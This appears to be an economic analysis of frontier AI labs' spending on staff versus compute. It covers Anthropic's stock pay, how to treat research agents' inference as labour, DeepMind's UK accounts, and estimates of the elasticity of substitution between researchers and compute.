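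The staff share was higher earlier in the year. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that personnel cost $3.15 billion in the first half. That makes the staff share 26% counting all compute and at most 34% counting only R&D compute, well below the earlier limit of 57%. The share fell to 15% in the third quarter mainly because the compute bill was more than twice the average for the first two quarters. The bill was higher partly because Anthropic paid more for short-term capacity.

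Anthropic leaves stock pay out of some of its measures. Its adjusted operating margin for the quarter was 15%, compared with −3% under standard accounting rules. Stock pay is still a cost to existing shareholders, because new shares reduce their portion of the company. Leaving it out can also change comparisons between people and AI. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, notes that in April, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel expense excluding stock. Including stock at the third quarter's proportions would make that expense 2.7 times as high.

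At the end of September, Anthropic still had $32.3 billion of expense to record for restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees receive on vesting. That is 30 times the $1.07 billion of stock expense it recorded in the third quarter. Recorded evenly over four years, it would come to about $2.0 billion a quarter. If the third quarter's stock expense had been that large, the staff share would have been 21%.

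The pattern could be very different if some of these awards depended on Anthropic's stock-market listing in November. Suppose $10 billion of the total was for work employees had already done. Recording it in one quarter, on top of the third quarter's other costs, would raise the staff share to 54%, and most of that quarter's "staff spending" would be for research from earlier years.

Anthropic's charge for matching employees' charitable donations is harder to classify. The company recorded $1.96 billion for this in the third quarter, more than its whole personnel expense. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treats the non-cash charge as a cost to shareholders. Counting it as staff pay would raise the staff share for the quarter from 15% to 27%.

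If the promise of matching donations helped Anthropic recruit people who wanted to give money away, the match should count as part of their pay, like a pension contribution. In that case, its cost should be spread over the years those people worked, instead of falling in the quarter when the company recorded it. Anthropic would probably have owed most of it even if it had hired nobody that quarter, so it is best left out of an estimate of what another researcher costs.

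### When the valuation changes

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to GIC (2026), which co-led the funding round. *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the listing price in November implied a value of $1.5 trillion. The shares opened 34% higher the next day, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

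For illustration, we assume that Anthropic granted all the stock in its third-quarter expense at the February valuation. The table shows the staff share under different ways of counting staff spending, with compute held at $9.9 billion.

| Staff spending counted, Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Staff share, all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits without stock | $0.6bn | 6% |
| Recorded personnel expense | $1.7bn | 15% |
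| Recorded expense plus donation matching | $3.7bn | 27% |
| Stock revalued at half the listing price | $2.7bn | 22% |
| Stock revalued at the listing price | $4.9bn | 33% |
| Stock revalued at the opening price | $6.3bn | 39% |

The revalued rows are only illustrations. Anthropic issued new shares during the year, so the price of each share rose by less than the value of the company. But appraisers often value employees' shares in a private company below the price investors pay for shares with extra rights, which would make the rise since the grant larger.

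The staff share rises overnight from 33% at the listing price to 39% at the opening price, even though the staff, their experiments and their chips haven't changed. If the stock later fell to half the listing price, the staff share would drop to 22%. An analyst who saw only that drop might conclude that Anthropic had started to replace researchers with compute.

Recorded expense is steadier because it doesn't change with the price of stock already granted. It does depend on the price of new grants, however, so a lab that gives every new hire the same number of shares, rather than a fixed dollar amount, will record more per hire as its valuation rises.

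Recorded expense can even rise when the stock loses value. Suppose the shares of our researcher's company fall by 80% instead of rising fivefold. The old grant now yields only $50,000 a year, so the lab adds a new one worth $200,000 a year to restore the package to $650,000. The lab records an expense of $850,000, because it still counts the old grant at $250,000 a year. If compute spending per researcher stays at $3 million, the recorded staff share rises from 18% to 22%, even though the package is still worth $650,000.

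### Stock for people who do no research

All these totals cover every employee, so comparing them with R&D compute overstates the importance of research labour. OpenAI's total staff pay in 2025, including stock, was about $7.3 billion, and its R&D payments to Microsoft were $10.59 billion. Staff pay was therefore 41% of the two combined.

To estimate what GPT-5 cost to run, Sevilla and colleagues had to separate research pay from other pay. They assigned 40% of staff pay to running models, matching the share of compute used for inference, and acknowledged that staff might not divide the same way. Applying this split to the whole year leaves $4.4 billion for research staff and lowers the staff share from 41% to 29%. Without stock it would be 7%. All three shares are too high if OpenAI also bought much R&D compute from other suppliers.

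The correction may be too large, because labs compete hardest for researchers and probably give them more stock than other employees. If researchers received 80% of OpenAI's stock and 60% of its cash pay, the staff share for R&D would be 34%. A lab could settle this by publishing stock pay by department, as many listed companies do.

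## AI agents whose research work is recorded as compute

Even a perfect measure of pay would miss some of a lab's research labour. When an AI agent debugs a training script, the lab records the cost as chip time, whereas it would record an engineer's work on the same script as pay. A lab that moves this work from employees to agents will report a lower staff share, even if it does as much research thinking and engineering as before.

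### The effective-labour formula

Whitfill and Wu add people and AI workers together:

L = H + A·K/c

L is the lab's total cognitive labour and H is its number of human researchers. K here stands for inference compute, A is again the quality of the lab's algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI worker needs when A is 1. The lab can therefore run A·K/c AI workers.

If a lab has 500 researchers and 2,000 chips for agents, and each AI worker needs four chips, then L, the total number of human and AI workers, is 1,000. If better algorithms halve the chips each AI worker needs, L rises to 1,500 with no increase in spending. When only a fraction of the inference serves research, Whitfill and Wu divide c, the number of chips per AI worker, by that fraction. If c is four and a quarter of the inference serves research, each AI research worker in effect needs 16 chips, and L is 625.

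The formula assumes an AI worker is a perfect substitute for a human researcher, so either can replace the other in any task and neither loses value as the other becomes plentiful. Whitfill and Wu make this assumption about a future system. They set AI's contribution to zero for the years before 2025, though they call 2024 a borderline case.

Today's agents probably don't meet the assumption. If they did, a lab that could hire people and rent compute freely would use only people or only agents, whichever did the work more cheaply, but the leading labs keep adding both. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58% on OpenAI's own index of AI research tasks, up from 42% for GPT-5.5 but still well short of full marks. Newer models have since overtaken it, and an index score doesn't measure the share of a researcher's job that a model can do.

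Counting copies of an agent can also overstate the work they do, because four agents on one problem are not four times as productive as one. OpenAI's "ultra" setting runs four agents in parallel by default, using more tokens to get faster and somewhat better results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 88.8% to 91.9%.

### Reclassifying a lab's budget

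Suppose a lab spends 100 on staff and 300 on experiments, so its staff share is 25%. It then adds 200 of inference for agents that write code and design experiments. Its compute bill rises to 500, and the staff share falls to 100/600, or 17%. If we count the agents as labour, the lab's spending on cognitive labour has tripled to 300, and labour's share has risen from 25% to 50%. An analyst who relied on the accounts, which record the agents as compute, would conclude that labour had become less important to the lab's research.

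The 50% is a share of spending, and the agents' share of the work depends on how much work a dollar of inference buys compared with a dollar of wages. If the two buy the same amount, the agents did two-thirds of the work. If inference buys five times as much, they did 91%, and if it buys a fifth as much, they did 29%. Spending is still the right measure for estimating an elasticity, provided that the lab buys human and agent labour at prices that reflect what each is worth to it.

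### Two models of people, agents and experiments

Cunningham and colleagues treat staff, experiment compute and the inference compute used by research agents as three inputs to research effort. For a cost-minimising lab with the example budget, the elasticities of research effort are 0.17 for staff, 0.50 for experiment compute and 0.33 for agent inference.

If a chip costs the same whether it runs agents or experiments, such a lab divides its chips so that one more would add the same amount to research effort in either use. Suppose research effort is still Cobb-Douglas, with the elasticity of 0.25 for cognitive labour that the original budget implied, and a dollar of inference does the same work as a dollar of wages. The lab would then get the most research effort by spending 150 on cognitive labour and 450 on experiments. Moving 150 from agents to experiments would raise its research effort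 by 14%. A lab that keeps spending 200 on agents presumably thinks cognitive labour has become more important than the 0.25 elasticity implies. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are evidence of a lab's beliefs about what each input adds, even when the lab doesn't minimise its costs exactly.

Their model accounts for the quality of agents as well as their number. They count effective AI workers as K·C^γ, where C is the model's capability and γ sets the weight of quality relative to quantity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Estimates from 2023 put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point on the index is equivalent to 16% to 35% more inference compute. The percentage gain in research effort from one more point is roughly γ times the agents' share of R&D spending.

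In their calibration, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point raised research effort by at least 15%. Agents would have to account for about half of all R&D spending to reach that threshold if γ is 0.3, and even all of it would not quite be enough if γ is 0.15. However, the estimates of γ are old and combine two studies of different tasks and models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the division of chips between uses to future research, but it gives a rule for which tasks people and agents should do. Agents can do a share α of the tasks, and on those tasks they are perfect substitutes for people. Let X be the work the agents can supply, measured in researchers. If α is below X/(H + X), the lab should put all its H people on the tasks that agents can't do. If α is higher, people should also do some of the tasks that agents can do, so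 that every task gets the same amount of labour.

In the second case, total cognitive output is H + X, as in Whitfill and Wu's formula. Agents can therefore substitute perfectly for people across a whole lab even if they can't do every task, provided they can do a large enough share for the number of agents the lab runs.

In the lab that spends 100 on staff and 200 on agents, that share is two-thirds if a dollar buys the same amount of work from each. The table shows what happens when the share is lower, using the paper's σ of 0.61 between tasks.

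| Share of tasks agents can do | Cognitive output (staff alone = 100) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 128 |
| 30% | 198 |
| 50% | 272 |
| Two-thirds or more | 300 |

If agents can do only a tenth of the tasks, the lab's 200 of inference spending yields 28 of extra output. The lab could still correctly reclassify the 200 as cognitive labour in its accounts, but adding it to the payroll would greatly overstate its research capacity.

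### How the classification affects forecasts

Both papers use past growth in research effort to judge whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress, and both leave agents out of that growth. *Efficiency vs Capability* examines whether acceleration could continue with a fixed number of chips and staff. The two conditions are that agents learn new tasks fast enough and that AI work per chip grows faster than research effort has grown. The paper estimates that work per chip rises 2.5-fold a year and research effort 2.4-fold, a ratio of 1.07 between their logarithmic growth rates. Both conditions hold in 49% of its simulations.

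The paper measures growth in research effort by growth in lab staff because it assumes that AI supplied little research labour during the period. The ratio is only slightly above 1. If agents raised annual growth in research labour by just over 6%, the ratio would fall below 1, and the paper's central estimate would no longer support a self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year, as staff and experiment compute roughly do, and leave out inference because they think its share of spending is still low. But an input with a small share of spending can still matter if it grows fast enough. If agents averaged 5% of R&D spending over six months in which their compute grew 100-fold, they would have raised research effort by about 26%, compared with about 70% from staff and experiments together. If algorithms still improved no faster, the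 return on research effort would be lower than Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

### What labs disclose about internal use

OpenAI publishes growth rates but not the absolute amounts. It reports that coding inference's share of research compute rose 100-fold over six months, and that its internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold over the same period. While its staff were testing GPT-5.6, average daily output per active researcher was more than twice the highest level for GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't measure research progress on their own.

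It isn't clear why compute grew so much faster than tokens. The token count seems to include teams such as sales and finance, whose use may have grown more slowly than researchers' use. Researchers may also have switched to larger models or longer tasks that need more compute per token. If so, the token count would understate the growth in spending on agents.

The 100-fold rise could fit very different budgets, because no starting level is given. The table uses the earlier example of a lab that spends 100 on staff and 500 on research compute, and varies only how much of that compute runs agents.

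| Agents' share of research compute | Share six months earlier, after 100-fold growth | Staff share | Cognitive labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 17% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 17% | 25% |
| 40% | 0.4% | 17% | 50% |

Anthropic's published totals don't separate out spending on agents either. R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, which should include researchers, their agents and their experiments. The $8.9 billion compute total for the same period covers agents, experiments and customers' use.

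Neely's comparison still allows a rough estimate of how much Anthropic uses Claude internally. At list prices, that use overtook the company's personnel expense excluding stock in April 2026. Personnel expense including stock averaged $525 million a month in the first half of the year. If stock made up the same proportion as in the third quarter, the rest was about $195 million a month, so internal use was worth at least that much at list prices.

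The cost to Anthropic was much lower. Sacra calculates that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times all compute and infrastructure expense, so the compute to serve customers cost at most 48 cents per dollar of revenue. The 85% margin that Palazzolo discusses would imply 15 cents. At those rates, the $195 million of internal use cost Anthropic $29 million to $94 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of its average monthly R&D spending. Customer discounts would make the cost lower still, and some of the use was probably outside research. But use has probably grown a great deal since April.

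Counting this spending as labour would have raised Anthropic's cognitive labour bill, including stock pay, by 6% to 18%. In April, this change would therefore have affected the staff share much less than the treatment of stock pay did.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. With agents at 6% of R&D spending and γ at 0.3, each additional point on the capabilities index would raise research effort by about 2%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues get 9% per point by spreading that gain over a 16-point rise in the index. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite an eightfold rise in the code each Anthropic engineer merges per day, but merging more code doesn't necessarily mean doing more research.

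Spending could also understate what agents contribute. When a lab's use of agents grows many times over within months, the lab has not yet settled on its preferred mix of inputs, so an extra dollar spent on inference may be worth far more to it than an extra dollar spent on anything else.

### Hard cases

Agents often launch training runs. Suppose an agent writes 2 million tokens while preparing one of Hugging Face's standard small trials, which cost about $450 to $900 each. At GPT-5.6 Sol's list price of $30 per million output tokens, the writing costs $60, or 6% to 12% of the combined cost. Only the $60 pays for work a person would otherwise do, because an engineer would have needed the same chips for the trial. A lab that counted the combined cost as AI labour would overstate its spending on that labour about eight- to sixteenfold.

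This division is less clear when an agent works differently from a person. An engineer might think for a day and run two trials where an agent would run twenty and keep the best. The extra eighteen trials are still experiments, because they use chips to learn how a model behaves. But they also replace some of the engineer's judgement, so the lab's research will look more compute-intensive after it adopts agents, even if every chip-hour is categorised correctly.

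Models that grade other models' answers during reinforcement learning are harder to classify. A model that rates a few thousand answers is doing a job that a lab could pay people to do. But no lab would pay people to rate hundreds of millions, so grading at that scale is better treated as part of the training run, although any cut-off is arbitrary.

Some agents do engineering that isn't research. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements that let the company serve more output from the same hardware. The consistent approach is to classify an agent's cost as the lab would classify the pay of an employee doing the same task. If OpenAI counts its inference engineers as research staff, the cost of these agents should count as research spending too.

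The price assigned to internal use matters more than any of these cases. If customers pay three times what inference costs, the 200 that our lab spends on agents is worth 600 at customer prices, and cognitive labour's share of the budget rises from 50% to 70%. Cost is the right basis if the lab has spare chips. If it is short of chips and turns customers away, each hour of internal use displaces a sale, which is an argument for using customer prices.

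But the same argument applies to experiments, because those chips could also serve customers. Valuing both uses at three times cost gives 600 for agents and 900 for experiments, which makes cognitive labour's share 44%. Valuing only the agents above cost overstates how much of the research budget goes to AI labour.

Customer prices also help pay for training the model, which the cost of inference leaves out. A researcher's salary similarly has to repay years of education. However, a lab that trains a model mainly to sell it would pay for the training anyway, so using the model internally adds little cost beyond inference.

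### What labs would need to publish

To reclassify the spending, outsiders need to know what a lab spends on internal inference in dollars, at cost, with research separate from other departments. For OpenAI, even one figure for the current share of research compute that goes to coding agents would turn its 100-fold growth into a usable time series. The figure should exclude the training runs that agents launch, which a lab could separate by labelling each job when it starts. Outsiders would also need a matching payroll figure for research staff, including stock.

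Cunningham and colleagues ask labs for inference spending by type of work over time, and for staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers. They also want to know how much progress a lab makes on real training problems when it spends a given sum on agents, on people, or on both. This comparison would show how much human work a dollar of inference replaces, which spending figures can't show.

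It would also help to know which tasks agents can do. *Efficiency vs Capability* describes a catalogue by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute. It divides Anthropic's model R&D into 378 task categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. Favaro and Wright publish only aggregate shares, so the paper instead estimates growth in α from the length of tasks that AI models can complete. With the ratings for each task and the cost of the agents that do it, an analyst could check whether Anthropic's agents are numerous and versatile enough to justify simply adding people and AI workers together.

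## DeepMind's UK accounts as a time series

DeepMind has had to publish its staff costs every year for about a decade. Google bought the lab in 2014, but the lab's main company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is still a UK company and files audited accounts there. Its figures go back to before the transformer, while public figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly recent.

The accounts are less informative than they seem. DeepMind sells its research only to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, and those companies also employ its staff and supply most of what it uses. Alphabet therefore decides which costs to charge to the UK company and at what price, and these decisions seem to have changed several times.

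### The figures since 2016

DeepMind reports its revenue, total administrative expenses and a line called "staff costs and other related costs". In the table, "other costs" means administrative expenses minus that line. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) covers 2021 and 2022, the 2024 edition covers 2023, and the 2025 edition covers 2024.

The earlier figures come from press coverage of the accounts. Staff costs for 2016 and 2017 are from eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London*, and revenue and losses for those years are from Business Insider. The 2018 figures are from Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. The 2019 and 2020 figures are from City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses* and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. Other costs for 2016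 to 2018 are approximate because they are calculated as revenue plus the loss, minus staff costs.

| Year | Revenue (£m) | Staff and related costs (£m) | Other costs (£m) | Staff costs per £1 of other costs | Break in the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 105 | about 62 | £1.70 | |
| 2017 | 54 | 200 | about 136 | £1.50 | |
| 2018 | 103 | 398 | about 175 | £2.30 | |
| 2019 | 266 | 473 | 244 | £1.90 | Google takes over the health business |
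| 2020 | 826 | no figure | no figure | no figure | Revenue starts to exceed costs |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 969 | 284 | £3.40 | |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 595 | 415 | £1.40 | Stock pay and related charges fall |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 826 | 564 | £1.50 | Merger with Google Brain |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,012 | 102 | £9.90 | Charges from other Alphabet companies fall |

The break in 2020 came from a change in how Alphabet funded the lab. In 2019, revenue covered 37% of DeepMind's costs. Loans had made up much of the shortfall, and City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reports that the company had £1.04 billion of debt in its 2018 accounts, £883 million of it owed to Alphabet. Later accounts include a £1.11 billion capital contribution from its owners, which probably means Alphabet wrote off this debt. Revenue tripled in 2020 and DeepMind made its first profit. Alphabet may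 simply have started to pay the full cost of the research plus a margin, though ITPro mentions a suggestion that this was "creative accounting".

DeepMind's staff costs fell by 39% in 2022. The company attributes the fall in its expenses to lower staff costs, "including stock based compensation and other related charges", but gives no separate figure for stock compensation. The lab is unlikely to have shrunk by nearly that much, and staff costs were back above £800 million a year later. DeepMind owed other Alphabet companies £441 million at the end of 2021 and £53 million at the end of 2022, so staff costs for 2021 may include an unusually large bill from late in the year.

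The largest break is in 2024, when other costs fell by 82% while staff costs rose by 22%. DeepMind attributes the fall in its expenses to "a reduction in recharges from group undertakings", meaning that other Alphabet companies billed it for less. Other costs are therefore an unreliable measure of compute, since the drop would otherwise imply that DeepMind gave up most of its chips while developing Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

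### Whether Google charges for its chips

DeepMind Technologies owns almost no equipment. At the end of 2024, its tangible assets were worth £176,000, all furniture and fixtures. It reported using 7.4 gigawatt-hours of energy that year, including office heating, which is an average of about 0.84 megawatts. Even if all that energy had powered AI chips, renting that much capacity would have cost only about $10 million a year at Nebius's average price.

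DeepMind doesn't seem to rent many chips from other companies either. The UK government's *Published reports* (2026) on how quickly businesses pay their suppliers lists £15 million of payments by DeepMind in the first half of 2026, while its costs in 2024 were over £1.1 billion. Nearly all of its compute must therefore come from Google, and the cost appears in DeepMind's accounts only if Google bills DeepMind for it.

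Google has billed DeepMind for some infrastructure. City AM quotes the 2019 accounts as attributing that year's expenses partly to "a rise in technical infrastructure". The accounts for 2021 to 2024 have no line for infrastructure, so any such charge is included in other costs, along with items such as office costs and donations to universities.

DeepMind's other costs in 2024 came to roughly $130 million, which is far too little to cover the lab's compute. It is about a fortieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on R&D compute. Most of the cost of DeepMind's chips must have been on another Alphabet company's books. The £564 million in 2023 could include a large compute charge, since a cut in recharges brought the figure down in 2024, but other Alphabet companies may also have been billing DeepMind for management or other services.

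The price of any compute that Google does charge for is unknown. UK rules exempt DeepMind from disclosing its transactions with other wholly owned Alphabet companies. DeepMind's auditor, Ernst & Young, reviewed its transfer pricing policy (the rules for what companies in the same group charge each other) and tested how the recharges were calculated. These checks make errors in the totals less likely, but the policy is not public.

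Tax rules generally require such prices to be close to what unrelated companies would agree, but that still allows a wide range. Suppose Google had provided DeepMind with chips in 2023 that cost £300 million to run but would have rented for £900 million. DeepMind's staff costs were £826 million, so staff would make up 73% of combined spending on staff and chips if the chips were priced at Google's cost, and 48% at the market price.

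### How DeepMind's revenue is set

DeepMind's revenue can't be used to value its research, because the revenue depends on the company's own costs. DeepMind says it calculates its fee by adding a margin to the cost of the work. Revenue exceeded administrative expenses by 9% in 2021, 7% in 2022 and 10% in 2023. With a 10% margin, an extra £100 million bill from Google for chips would raise DeepMind's revenue by £110 million, even if the lab did the same research.

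In 2024 the gap between revenue and expenses rose to 19%. At the previous year's margin, revenue would have been about £100 million lower. Alphabet may have agreed to a higher margin once it removed some charges from the cost base, or the fee may include an adjustment for earlier years. DeepMind returns some of its profit to the group, and it paid its parent a dividend of £175 million in 2023.

### Which researchers are in the accounts

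Other Alphabet companies employ everyone who works for DeepMind Technologies and charge it for the cost. These charges make up the entire staff line for 2024, so the figure depends on which people Alphabet assigns to the UK company. The accounts don't list those people's teams or locations.

The company has no branches outside the UK, so the pay of Google DeepMind's researchers in California is presumably in other companies' accounts. This became a bigger problem in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The UK company reports that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company". If so, its accounts still cover roughly the old DeepMind, which is now only part of the lab.

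Staff costs rose by 39% in the year of the merger. Some of the increase could come from Google Brain staff whom Alphabet reassigned to the UK company, although a recovery from the low stock charges of 2022 would also raise staff costs. The company also changed how it describes its business. Its 2022 accounts mention "the research and application of cutting edge machine learning", while its 2023 accounts call it "AI systems development". The new wording may mean its staff now do more product work, which would make the later staff costs a worse measure of research labour.

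Another break in the series is likely. Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (August 2026) announced changes to Google DeepMind's teams. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google is concentrating its AI leadership in California and that some London staff are leaving. If a researcher moves from London to California, their pay will probably disappear from the UK accounts even though they still work for the same lab.

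### Cost per employee

DeepMind's accounts for 2019 to 2024 don't give an average number of employees, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, so they can't be used on their own to calculate an average cost per employee. CompTrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a page on a company-data site, lists the company as having zero employees. Other UK subsidiaries do report the number. OpenAI's had 110 staff in 2025, at an average cost of £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

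DeepMind's headcount has to be estimated from outside sources. City AM cites an eFinancialCareers estimate of about £478,000 per head, including pensions and travel. If that refers to the 2018 accounts, it implies a staff of roughly 840. ITPro put the workforce at over 1,000 when the 2020 results came out. If DeepMind had at least 1,000 staff in 2021 and 2022, the average cost per person was at most £970,000 in the first year and £595,000 in the second. These limits are too loose to show a trend, and the drop between them comes entirely from the fall in recorded staff costs.

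Staff costs were 2.5 times as high in 2024 as in 2018, but cost per employee could have risen or fallen, depending on how much the number of staff grew. Before adjusting for inflation, the average cost rose by 27% if the number of staff doubled and fell by 15% if it tripled.

Because the headcounts are missing, Whitfill and Wu divide DeepMind's staff costs by headcount estimates from PitchBook, a business-data company, and use the resulting wages in their regressions. This works only if the costs and the headcount cover the same people. For example, if the £1,012 million in the 2024 accounts paid for 2,000 people, the average was £506,000 per person. But if a data provider also counted 3,000 Google DeepMind employees whose pay is recorded elsewhere, the calculated average would be £202,000.

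### The case for using the accounts anyway

DeepMind's accounts are better evidence of the growth of labour costs than most alternatives. Job adverts and salary websites give pay for particular roles, often without stock, and the people who report their pay may not be typical. The accounts give an audited total for staff costs, including stock, and cover years when other labs published little or did not yet exist.

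Errors of a constant proportion also matter less for growth than for levels. If the accounts always left out 40% of the lab's pay, they would greatly understate total pay but still give the right growth rate. The same is true of cost per employee if the headcount estimates are always too high by the same proportion. This argument is strongest for 2016 to 2018, before the breaks in the table, and weakest for comparisons across the 2023 merger, because the headcount may have started to include people whose pay the accounts leave out.

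The choice of years makes a big difference as well. Staff costs grew by only 4% in total between 2021 and 2024, but by 70% between 2022 and 2024. Averaging neighbouring years reduces the effect of the odd figures for 2021 and 2022:

| Period | Average staff costs per year (£m) | Annual growth since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 436 | |
| 2021–2022 | 782 | 22% |
| 2023–2024 | 919 | 8% |

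The slowdown could be real, or it could reflect a change in which staff Alphabet assigns to the UK company. From 2016 to 2024, staff costs grew by about 33% a year.

That is much slower than the threefold and fourfold annual growth in compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. The accounts don't show whether Google DeepMind's compute grew as quickly, but even a much lower rate would have reduced the staff share. If a lab spends equally on staff and compute, and then staff costs grow by 33% while compute costs double, the staff share falls from 50% to 40% in a year. Applying this calculation to Google DeepMind would require an outside estimate of how many of Google's chips the lab uses.

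## Estimating the elasticity of substitution from lab data

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ from AI lab data. They measured how compute per employee changed with wages and the price of compute. They fitted two versions of their model to the same data and got opposite answers.

### The data

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023. Each observation is one lab in one year. The years listed give 25 observations, but the regressions use 27. All prices are in 2023 dollars.

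| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (H) | PitchBook's headcounts | Research staff are a constant fraction of all staff |
| Training compute (K_training) | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up by lab and year | A year without a major model has the same training compute as the year before |
| Research compute (K_research) | One third of training compute | A ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024 holds for every lab and year |
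| Wage (w) | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), divided by headcount; for other years, job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Salary is always 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute (r) | Epoch AI's GPU rental prices, per computing operation | Each lab used the chips that seem likely for that year |

Whitfill and Wu looked for the salary of a mid-level research scientist where they had no financial accounts. They consider the research compute figures the crudest of the five.

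### Two regressions

Taking logarithms of the earlier condition for the cheapest mix gives the baseline regression:

ln(K_research/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

The constant contains the weight γ from the CES function. If we plot compute per employee against the relative price, both in logarithms, the slope of the best-fitting line is σ. Each lab has its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within each lab over time, not from lasting differences between labs.

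The other version assumes that a lab needs bigger experiments as its models grow. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, E = x · K_research/K_training, where x again reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. One such experiment costs r · K_training/x, so the cheapest mix satisfies

ln(E/H) = σ · ln(w · x/(r · K_training)) + constant

Writing out E and moving K_training to the right-hand side gives

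ln(K_research/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln K_training + constant

This is the baseline regression with training compute as an extra variable. In both regressions, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ as the coefficient on the relative price. The table shows their results, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, baseline | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
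| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

With a σ of 2.58, a lab would use about 380 times as much compute per employee if compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labs need experiments and staff in fixed proportions.

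Standard errors based on only four labs are probably too small. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in their data, which raised the standard errors of the main estimates to 0.66 and 0.42. Even then, the ranges within two standard errors of the estimates don't overlap, so noisy data alone can't easily explain the disagreement.

The two estimates of σ differ because they use different measures of the price of research. The baseline uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages over the decade while labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Together, these trends imply a σ above 1. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. The same growing share then implies a σ below 1.

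When Whitfill and Wu posted the work on the Effective Altruism Forum, they said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to pick one, and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck for automated research. They argued that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the coefficient on the relative price, yet it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. They admitted that this argument was far from airtight, because adding a variable to a wrong model can make its estimates worse. The later paper doesn't choose between the versions and notes that the baseline has better data.

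### What the one-third assumption does

If research compute is always a third of training compute, then E is always x/3. OpenAI would have run exactly as many near-frontier experiments in 2016 as in 2024. Putting K_research = K_training/3 into the near-frontier regression and solving for headcount gives

ln H = σ · ln(r · K_training/w) + constant

Research compute has dropped out of the equation, so σ is now the percentage by which headcount rises when the cost of a training run, measured in wages, rises by 1%. If headcount grew tenfold while that cost grew a thousandfold, σ would be one third, regardless of how many experiments the lab ran.

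The model requires the coefficient on training compute to be 1 − σ, but Whitfill and Wu estimate it without that restriction. Their published σ of −0.10 is therefore minus the response of headcount to the relative price, holding training compute fixed. It means that when compute was 1% cheaper relative to wages, labs had about 0.1% more staff than their training compute would otherwise predict. This is almost no evidence about whether researchers can make up for missing experiments. The tables don't report the coefficient on training compute, so readers can't check whether it is close to the 1.10 that the model requires when σ is −0.10.

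The one-third assumption also undermines the reason for preferring the near-frontier version. It sets research compute at a fixed fraction of training compute, so adding training compute as a variable controls for part of the outcome. The coefficient on the relative price could then shrink sharply even if the baseline were correct.

Suppose the true σ is 2.58 and headcount rises by 0.5% for every 1% rise in the relative price. Training compute then rises by 3.08% for every 1% rise in the relative price. Suppose also that seven-eighths of the variation in training compute that the relative price doesn't explain comes from compute per employee, and the rest from independent changes in headcount. Adding training compute to the regression would change the price coefficient to 2.58 − 7/8 × 3.08, or about −0.1. Both published estimates could therefore arise if compute and labour are strong substitutes.

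The size of the ratio is also wrong, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. A commenter on the forum post calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 combined at about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. That would cost around $30 million, but the company reportedly recorded $1 billion for research compute in 2024 alone.

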